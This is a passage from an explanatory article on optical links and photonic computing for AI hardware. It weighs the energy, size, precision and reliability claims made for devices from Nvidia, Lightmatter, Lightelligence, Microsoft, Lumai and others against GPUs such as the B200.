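The team then gave each FPGA one layer of a five-layer network that removes noise from images. Each FPGA passed finished images straight to the next, so all five could work at once. They processed 1,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in 105 microseconds. One GPU took 15.6 milliseconds, or 149 times as long, although its rated arithmetic speed was almost nine times as high.

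The 100-fold figure therefore compares five specially programmed chips with one general-purpose chip on a tiny task. The paper's count of operations implies that each layer has a single filter with 25 weights, or 125 in the whole network. The GPU could in theory have done the arithmetic in 12 microseconds, so it used less than 0.1% of its capacity.

The overhead of starting many small programs seems a more likely explanation for the GPU's measured time than the memory wall. Tao and colleagues blame the memory wall because the GPU had to store its results after each layer and fetch them again for the next, but this is probably not the main cause. The images take up about 4 megabytes, so writing and reading them for all five layers would move about 40 megabytes. At 300 gigabytes per second, a plausible rate for a graphics card, that takes less than 0.15 milliseconds, or 1% of the measured time.

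A comparison with the same five FPGAs joined by copper would show how much of the speed-up came from the optical links. Each link carried about 310 gigabits per second on average, which copper can also carry over a short distance, and the FPGAs were already doing useful arithmetic 95% of the time. Most of the speed-up probably came from giving each layer its own chip. The switch is the more useful result, because it could let a data centre rearrange the connections between chips without converting the signals at every junction.

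### Lasers, heat and repair

Silicon emits light very poorly, so manufacturers make lasers from materials such as indium phosphide and gallium arsenide. China controls around 80% of the supply of these materials, according to Tom's Hardware, and the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent have orders booked years ahead. Frederic Gardes, who studies silicon photonics at the University of Southampton, calls lasers "the weakest link".

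Lasers also wear out. Bayvel warns that if a laser inside the package fails, the owner might have to replace the whole board. Nvidia avoids this by putting the lasers in 18 removable modules on each Quantum-X switch. Each module supplies eight ports, according to Lockwood in *Spectrum-X Photonics*, so a single fault might still interrupt several connections.

The early reliability data are encouraging. In tests by Meta and Broadcom that Kohli and Teissier cite, the optical units ran for more than a million device-hours with no brief interruptions. The rate of permanent failures was below 66 per billion hours for each 0.8-terabit unit. A 51.2-terabit switch contains 64 such units, so it should fail less than once in 27 years. A data centre with 1,000 switches could still have a failure about every ten days, and a broken link can force a training run to restart from its last saved point.

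Heat is another difficulty because co-packaging puts the optics beside a very hot chip. A microring's wavelength shifts as it warms, so control circuits have to keep it matched to the laser. Liquid cooling helps. ServerNews reports a median temperature of 36°C for the optics in Lambda's switches, compared with 51°C for pluggable modules.

Manufacturing may limit supply for longer. According to a TrendForce analysis summarised in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*, the yield of the optical parts, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging could all constrain production. AI chips need the same kind of packaging, so if factories cannot expand fast enough, packaging more optical parts could mean producing fewer AI chips.

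Faster links also don't speed up the memory at either end. Optics can ease the memory wall only indirectly, by letting more chips share a model so that each has less to read. Seventy-two chips can together read their memory nine times as fast as eight. But more chips then have to exchange results, and every exchange takes some minimum time even with unlimited bandwidth.

### Shainline's case for light and superconductors

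Jeffrey Shainline, a physicist then at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued in *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (2020) that a machine on the scale of the human brain should use light for communication and superconducting electronics for calculation.

He believes general intelligence requires many specialised processors to combine their information quickly, so a signal should be able to reach any neuron from any other in a few steps. In a random network of a million neurons, each one needs about 1,000 connections to keep the average path to two steps, since 1,000 times 1,000 is a million. With 100 million neurons, each needs 10,000 connections.

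An electronic circuit has to charge every wire it drives, so it cannot easily signal thousands of others directly. Engineers instead have circuits take turns on a shared network, which causes delays when many neurons fire together. Shainline cites a design that would fit 250 million electronic neurons on one silicon wafer but limit them to firing ten times a second. A pulse of light can split among thousands of waveguides if it starts with enough photons.

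He proposes calculating with Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. They work in about 50 picoseconds and use very little energy, but the whole machine has to be kept at about 4 kelvin (−269°C), and cooling it multiplies the power needed by about a thousand. At that temperature, however, detectors can register a single photon, whereas comparable detectors at room temperature need several thousand. Silicon can also work as a light source at 4 kelvin, so the machine would not need exotic laser materials.

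Shainline estimates that a 300-millimetre wafer could hold a million neurons with 1,000 connections each. A machine with 10 billion neurons, about the scale of the human cortex, would need 10,000 wafers and fill a cube two metres on a side. It would use 10 kilowatts, or 10 megawatts with cooling, and run 30,000 times as fast as a brain.

If such a machine did the work of 30,000 brains, it would use about 330 watts per brain, roughly 17 times what a real brain uses. Whether it would be more efficient than ordinary chips again depends on Carlsmith's estimate. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the machine would do about a third as much arithmetic per joule as a B200 does with 4-bit numbers. If a brain does 10^17, it would do about 30 times as much as the B200.

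The power estimate also assumes that the light sources convert 10^-4 of their energy into light. The first link that Shainline's team built on a chip had an overall efficiency of 5 × 10^-7, and Shainline wanted 10^-3 for large systems. If the light sources were only as efficient as that whole link, the machine could need about 2 gigawatts, roughly as much as all of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025.

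By 2020 the team had made all the main components but had not combined them into a complete system. *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses* (2022) describes artificial synapses that respond to one photon, and *Programmable Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses with Integrated Multi-State Memory* (2023) describes a version that can also store several settings. In *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), Shainline and two colleagues report that they have also demonstrated the calculations of dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's inputs. The cortex-sized machine would need about 10 trillion synapses.

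Shainline left NIST in October 2024 to found Great Sky, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Jeff Shainline*. Great Sky (2026) announced that it had raised $14 million and completed its chip designs for manufacture (tape-out). *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026) reports the company's claim that its device can process video more than a million times faster than conventional models. A finished design is still some way from a working product, and a claim that large needs testing on a task people already use GPUs for.

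Shainline called shared communication networks the main obstacle to reaching AGI with electrical connections. Progress since 2020 counts against this, because AI models that write operating systems and prove theorems run on chips that share networks. Those models can exchange data in large scheduled blocks, so they do not need every unit to signal thousands of others at any moment. His argument is stronger for machines that imitate the brain's spiking neurons, but nobody yet knows how to train one to be generally intelligent. Shainline acknowledges that better hardware "will not lead to AGI without further theoretical insights".

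## Calculating with light

Optical links leave all the arithmetic to ordinary chips. A photonic processor does some of it with light, usually multiplying a grid of weights by a list of inputs. Supporters hope to cut the energy this step takes by a factor of ten or more. Developers could then run more AI on the same power supply, but would still have to train it with the same methods.

*Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) says calculating with light has an advantage because there are no wires to charge and many colours can pass through the same component at once. As with optical links, the advantage does not come from light travelling faster than an electrical signal.

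### How a mesh of interferometers multiplies

One well-established design is a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each interferometer has two waveguides. A beam splitter mixes the light from both equally, a phase shifter delays the light in one of them by a fraction of a wavelength, and a second splitter mixes the two beams again. The two waves reinforce each other where their crests coincide and cancel where a crest meets a trough. The delay therefore determines how much of each input reaches each output.

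Suppose the incoming waves have heights a and b, which represent two numbers. Leaving out some details of phase, the outgoing waves have heights

output 1 = a cos θ + b sin θ

output 2 = b cos θ − a sin θ

where θ is an angle set by the delay. If a is 3, b is 4 and the delay makes cos θ 0.6 and sin θ 0.8, the outputs are 5 and 0. The light has done four multiplications and two additions just by passing through.

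To handle more inputs, engineers connect interferometers in a mesh so that every input can mix with every other. A mesh for 64 inputs needs 2,016 interferometers. One mesh cannot represent every grid of weights, because it only redistributes the light. *Programmable recirculating bricks mesh architecture for photonic neural networks* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to use two meshes with a row of components between them that make each beam stronger or weaker. According to a theorem about matrices, this arrangement can represent any grid of real numbers. Detectors at the far end read the results. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) traces neural networks on such meshes to a laboratory processor that recognised vowels using 56 interferometers.

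*Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) explains that each weight depends on more than one interferometer, so a conventional computer has to work out all the settings together. For a 12-by-12 grid, this can take about 1.5 milliseconds, according to Zhu and colleagues. The delay hardly matters if the weights then stay fixed, but it is a serious problem for attention in a Transformer, which multiplies two sets of numbers that the model has just calculated from the text. Zhu and colleagues consider meshes unsuitable for attention and favour designs that can change both sets of numbers quickly.

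### Why the advantage depends on size

Digital chips supply the inputs and use the results, so converters have to turn N numbers into light and N results back into digital form. The light does N² multiplications. If each conversion takes 1 picojoule, an illustrative figure, the 2N conversions use 2N/N², or 2/N, picojoules per multiplication. The table gives this energy in femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule).

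| N | Conversions | Multiplications | Energy per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 | 250 fJ |
| 64 | 128 | 4,096 | 31 fJ |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,048,576 | 2 fJ |

A B200 uses about 220 femtojoules for a 4-bit multiplication and the addition that goes with it, counting everything on the chip. By this calculation, light has no energy advantage at N = 8, a sevenfold advantage at N = 64 and a hundredfold advantage at N = 1,024.

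However, the calculation leaves out the energy needed to load the weights. Loading a new grid takes N² conversions, so if the processor uses each weight only once, every multiplication uses at least 1 picojoule, however large the grid is. If a thousand lists of inputs pass through before the weights change, loading adds only 1 femtojoule per multiplication. A photonic processor therefore needs to reuse its weights heavily, just as a GPU does to get round the memory wall.

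Holding the weights in place can also take power. The usual phase shifter is a tiny heater, and *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each one in a mesh uses 25 milliwatts. At a billion inputs per second, that comes to 25 picojoules per multiplication, more than 100 times what a B200 uses. The light's passage through the mesh needs no power but the heaters do, although engineers often describe multiplication in a mesh as needing none. Some materials keep their setting without power, but they are less mature.

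The laser also uses energy, and it has to supply extra light because every interferometer absorbs or scatters a little. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the loss at 0.23 decibels per interferometer, and light may have to cross N + 1 of them. At N = 64, about 3% of the light gets through. At N = 1,024, the loss is 236 decibels, and the laser would have to supply about 50,000 joules for one photon to reach the other end. Meshes made from these components cannot be large enough to reach 2 femtojoules per multiplication.

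Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues then estimated how efficient complete processors could be, counting lasers, converters and the power needed to hold the weights, but not main memory. Under assumptions they call optimistic but realistic, meshes could reach about 10 trillion operations per joule, grids of microrings about 15 trillion and crossbars only 0.4 trillion. These figures assume 8-bit inputs and roughly 4-bit weights. The B200, a GPU already on sale, does about 9 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers and about half that with 8-bit ones. The best photonic designs would therefore be roughly one to three times as efficient as the B200.

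Zhu and colleagues are more hopeful. In their simulation, which includes memory, a crossbar design that changes both sets of numbers quickly used less energy per operation than a B200. But Zhu helped develop that design, and a simulation is a much weaker test than a working machine.

### Processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence

Published efficiency figures for photonic processors vary widely, partly because they cover different parts of the machine. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives 160 trillion operations per joule for the Taichi processor, but this covers only the chip. For PACE, a packaged processor made by Lightelligence, the figure is 4.21 trillion without the laser and 2.38 trillion with it, so the laser uses more than 40% of the power.

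PACE solves a kind of optimisation problem rather than running a neural network for AI. In *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025), Lightelligence's Maurice Steinman explains that its inputs are either light or dark, and that the results pass repeatedly through a 64-by-64 grid of weights until they settle. PACE solves the problem in 5 nanoseconds, which Dumé reports is 500 times faster than the best GPU systems.

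Lightmatter's processor, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, is a better test for AI. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports that the processor ran the image model ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games, all unmodified and with nearly the accuracy of a 32-bit digital system. The processor has four 128-by-128 grids and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light.

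That is about 0.82 trillion operations per joule. A B200 should reach roughly 2.25 trillion with 16-bit numbers, so the photonic processor uses nearly three times as much energy per operation. The photonic processor's figure includes the converters, which are inside the package, but not the host processors in each server. Making 1.6 watts of light also takes more than 1.6 watts of electricity. If the lasers are separate and 10% efficient, they draw 16 watts, which lowers the figure to 0.70 trillion.

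This machine also does its multiplying electronically. Light carries each input to many places at once, and electronic circuits apply the weights and add up the results. Zhu and colleagues explain that Lightmatter moved the weights into the electronics so that they could change quickly. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* therefore classes both companies' processors as hybrids. Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, told heise online in *First light processors operate AI efficiently* that the company had demonstrated "a non-transistor-based technology", but the package contains 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components.

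### Microsoft's analog optical computer

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital signals. Sixteen tiny LEDs represent the inputs. Lenses spread their light over a panel whose pixels hold the weights, and 16 detectors add up the light that gets through. Analog electronics then apply a nonlinear function and send the results back to the LEDs. Each trip around this loop takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts the signals to digital numbers only after they have settled, usually after about nine trips.

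This loop also helps with noise, which is a serious problem when the brightness of a beam represents a number. The researchers use equilibrium models, neural networks that repeat the same step until the answer stops changing. Suppose each trip around the loop halves the distance to the right answer but adds an error of 1%. The error then never grows beyond 2%, however many trips there are. In an ordinary network with many layers, errors can build up from one layer to the next.

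The approach works on a very small scale. The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and reproduced two simple curves. Its image labels matched those of a software copy 99.8% of the time. But a digital computer first reduces each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. With 256 weights, that computer does about 85% of the multiplications, and the optics do the rest.

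Microsoft projects that a future optical computer could perform 500 trillion operations per joule, making it more than 100 times as efficient as a GPU. The projection assumes a machine with 25 optical modules, 100 million weights and an estimated power of 800 watts, running at 2 gigahertz. The existing machine does about 26 billion operations a second, and an RTX 4090 graphics card can do more than 3,000 times as many. Kalinin and colleagues argue that growing industries already manufacture all the components, but they acknowledge that shrinking each module to about 4 centimetres will be a challenge.

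Berloff, Koptev and Malkov (2026), in *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data*, tested how well the software copy could predict whether lenders had approved or refused mortgages. It scored 94.6%, compared with 97.9% for a standard method. Simulating seven hardware flaws did not measurably lower the score, which supports Microsoft's reply about noise. The gap seems to come mostly from the kind of model that suits the machine, since an ordinary neural network with about as many weights scored 97.2%. Choosing a noise-tolerant model may therefore solve the noise problem but lower accuracy somewhat.

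### A nonlinear chip and a fixed classifier

A neural network needs a nonlinear step between its layers. Without one, two layers of multiplication have the same effect as a single layer with different weights. Light is poorly suited to this step because beams usually pass through each other without interacting, so most photonic processors do it electronically. *Single chip photonic deep neural network with accelerated training* (2022) describes a compromise in which a detector absorbs some of the light and the resulting current changes how the rest passes through.

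A team at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to compute nonlinear functions with light alone. As Scheffler (2025) explains in *Penn Engineers First to Train AI at Lightspeed*, the beam carrying the data passes through a thin semiconductor while a second beam shines on the material from above. Changing the pattern of the second beam changes how the material absorbs or amplifies the first. The team can therefore reprogram the nonlinear function, and train the network, without altering the chip.

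Optics and Photonics News' *Photonic Chips Go Nonlinear* reports that a network with four inputs and three outputs identified iris flowers with almost 96% accuracy, compared with 86% for a linear one. A larger network recognised four voice commands 92% of the time. The standard iris dataset covers only 150 flowers, so the iris task is a test of the physics more than of AI. Neither article gives a measured figure for the promised energy savings, and such a figure would have to include the energy used by the second beam.

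Nonlinear steps will add little to the total energy use if engineers can make them efficient enough. *Femto-joule threshold reconfigurable all-optical nonlinear activators for picosecond pulsed optical neural networks* sets a target of less than 30 femtojoules each. With 64 outputs, that would add less than half a femtojoule per multiplication.

The University of Sydney's chip is even simpler. The university's *Sydney researchers build ultra-compact AI chip operating at speed of light* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 90 to 99% "in simulations and experiments" on more than 10,000 medical images. The team's earlier *Inverse-designed nanophotonic neural network accelerators for ultra-compact optical computing* (Sved, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.1% for the simulated chip and 90% for the real one, which was tested on 60 images. With so few images, the real chip's true accuracy could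 easily be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

The physical chip is a patch of silicon 30 micrometres long, etched in a pattern that steers light from 15 inputs towards one of six outputs. Software first reduces each image to 15 numbers. The etched pattern determines the weights, so they cannot be changed after manufacture. Light crosses the patch in about a picosecond, but heaters set the inputs, and Zhu and colleagues put the response time of comparable devices at 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds. Sved and colleagues attached a cooler to keep the temperature steady, and do not report the system's energy use. Xiaoke Yi, who leads the team, acknowledged "ongoing challenges around scalability and system integration" in Laser Focus World's *Photons power AI chip, calculations at speed of light* (2026).

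| Device | Largest grid | Precision | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit format | 0.82 |
| Lightelligence PACE | 64 × 64 | 1-bit inputs | 2.38 |
| Microsoft | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | not measured (500 projected) |
| Pennsylvania (iris test) | 4 × 3 | analog | not measured |
| Sydney | 15 × 6 | analog | not measured |
| Nvidia B200, for comparison | – | 4-bit | 9 |

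### Size, precision and temperature

Optical components are far larger than transistors because they cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of light. Each of Lightmatter's grids, including the circuits around it, measures 14 by 25 millimetres, or about 21,000 square micrometres per weight. A modern digital chip could fit about two million transistors in that space. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 900 square micrometres for a compact phase shifter that holds its setting without power. Even at that size, 70 billion weights would cover 63 square metres.

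Zhu and colleagues reply that counting components is misleading, because one component can process many colours at once. This increases speed but not storage, since a component normally applies the same weight to every colour. A processor smaller than the model has to load the model's weights piece by piece from electronic memory. Engineers do not yet have a practical optical equivalent of that memory. Materials that hold a weight without power are slow to rewrite, and some wear out after too many changes.

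Others are trying to fit in more weights. The startup Neurophos claims that its modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than standard ones. *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* (Jacobs) describes the company's plan for a 1,000 by 1,000 grid. Most of the chip's energy would still go into conversions, and mass production is several years away. Microsoft uses the space above the chip, where a panel can hold 4 million weights. Its plan needs 1,000 modules for 2 billion weights, so a model with 70 billion would need about 35,000 modules.

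More precise converters use more power. In the model that Zhu and colleagues use, each extra bit doubles a converter's power, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. They call this a "precision wall". Lightmatter sees an opportunity in the move to 4-bit numbers in ordinary AI chips, because photonic processors need less precision than they once did. But the same change makes digital chips more efficient, so photonic processors have to be more efficient to beat them.

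Phase shifters often work by heating the waveguide, so stray heat also changes the weights. Small manufacturing errors have a similar effect, and they add up as light passes through one interferometer after another. Designers can reduce the problem by choosing networks that tolerate errors. Sved and colleagues deliberately disturbed the phases of their inputs and found that many images still produced the right answer. Training on the chip itself may also help, because it can adjust for that chip's flaws. *Metadevices that compute* describes a photonic network trained entirely on the chip.

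### Running language models

The largest models announced as running on optical hardware are, by far, Meta's language models Llama 8B and 70B, which have 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) reports that the British company's Iris Nova server runs both in real time. The server uses digital processors to manage the work and an optical engine for the main calculations. In its press release, Lumai (2026) claims energy savings of up to 90%. If that figure applies to the whole server, it equals about eight years of energy-efficiency gains at the pace between Nvidia's A100 and B200. But ServerNews' *Lumai анонсировала «оптические» ИИ-серверы Iris с фотонными ускорителями инференса* notes that the company had not disclosed technical details, so outsiders cannot tell what the 90% covers.

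In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT demonstrated a photonic processor working beside an AMD GPU on a language model. The photonic processor computed a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into waves of different frequencies, in place of a computationally intensive part of attention. The Russian technology site iXBT.com points out that Q.ANT gave no comparison of speed or energy use, so the demonstration shows that the method works but not that it is faster or uses less energy.

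Lumai and Neurophos both see a use for optical computing in prefill, the stage when a language model processes a prompt before it starts to generate an answer. This is a sensible choice because prefill reuses each weight for all the prompt's tokens. Optical computing is less useful when the model generates its answer.

Llama 70B is also small by current standards. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, has 22 times as many weights if each takes 8 bits, or 45 times as many if each takes 4. Lumai's server runs only models that Meta trained on ordinary chips. Researchers have trained only tiny networks with light, so there is no evidence yet that photonic processors could reduce the cost of training a frontier model.

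In 2025, Lightmatter presented its processor as research for the future and wrote that "today, the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". It also wrote that there was no clear practical solution for a scalable replacement for today's main memory. A much better optical multiplier would therefore still face the memory wall.
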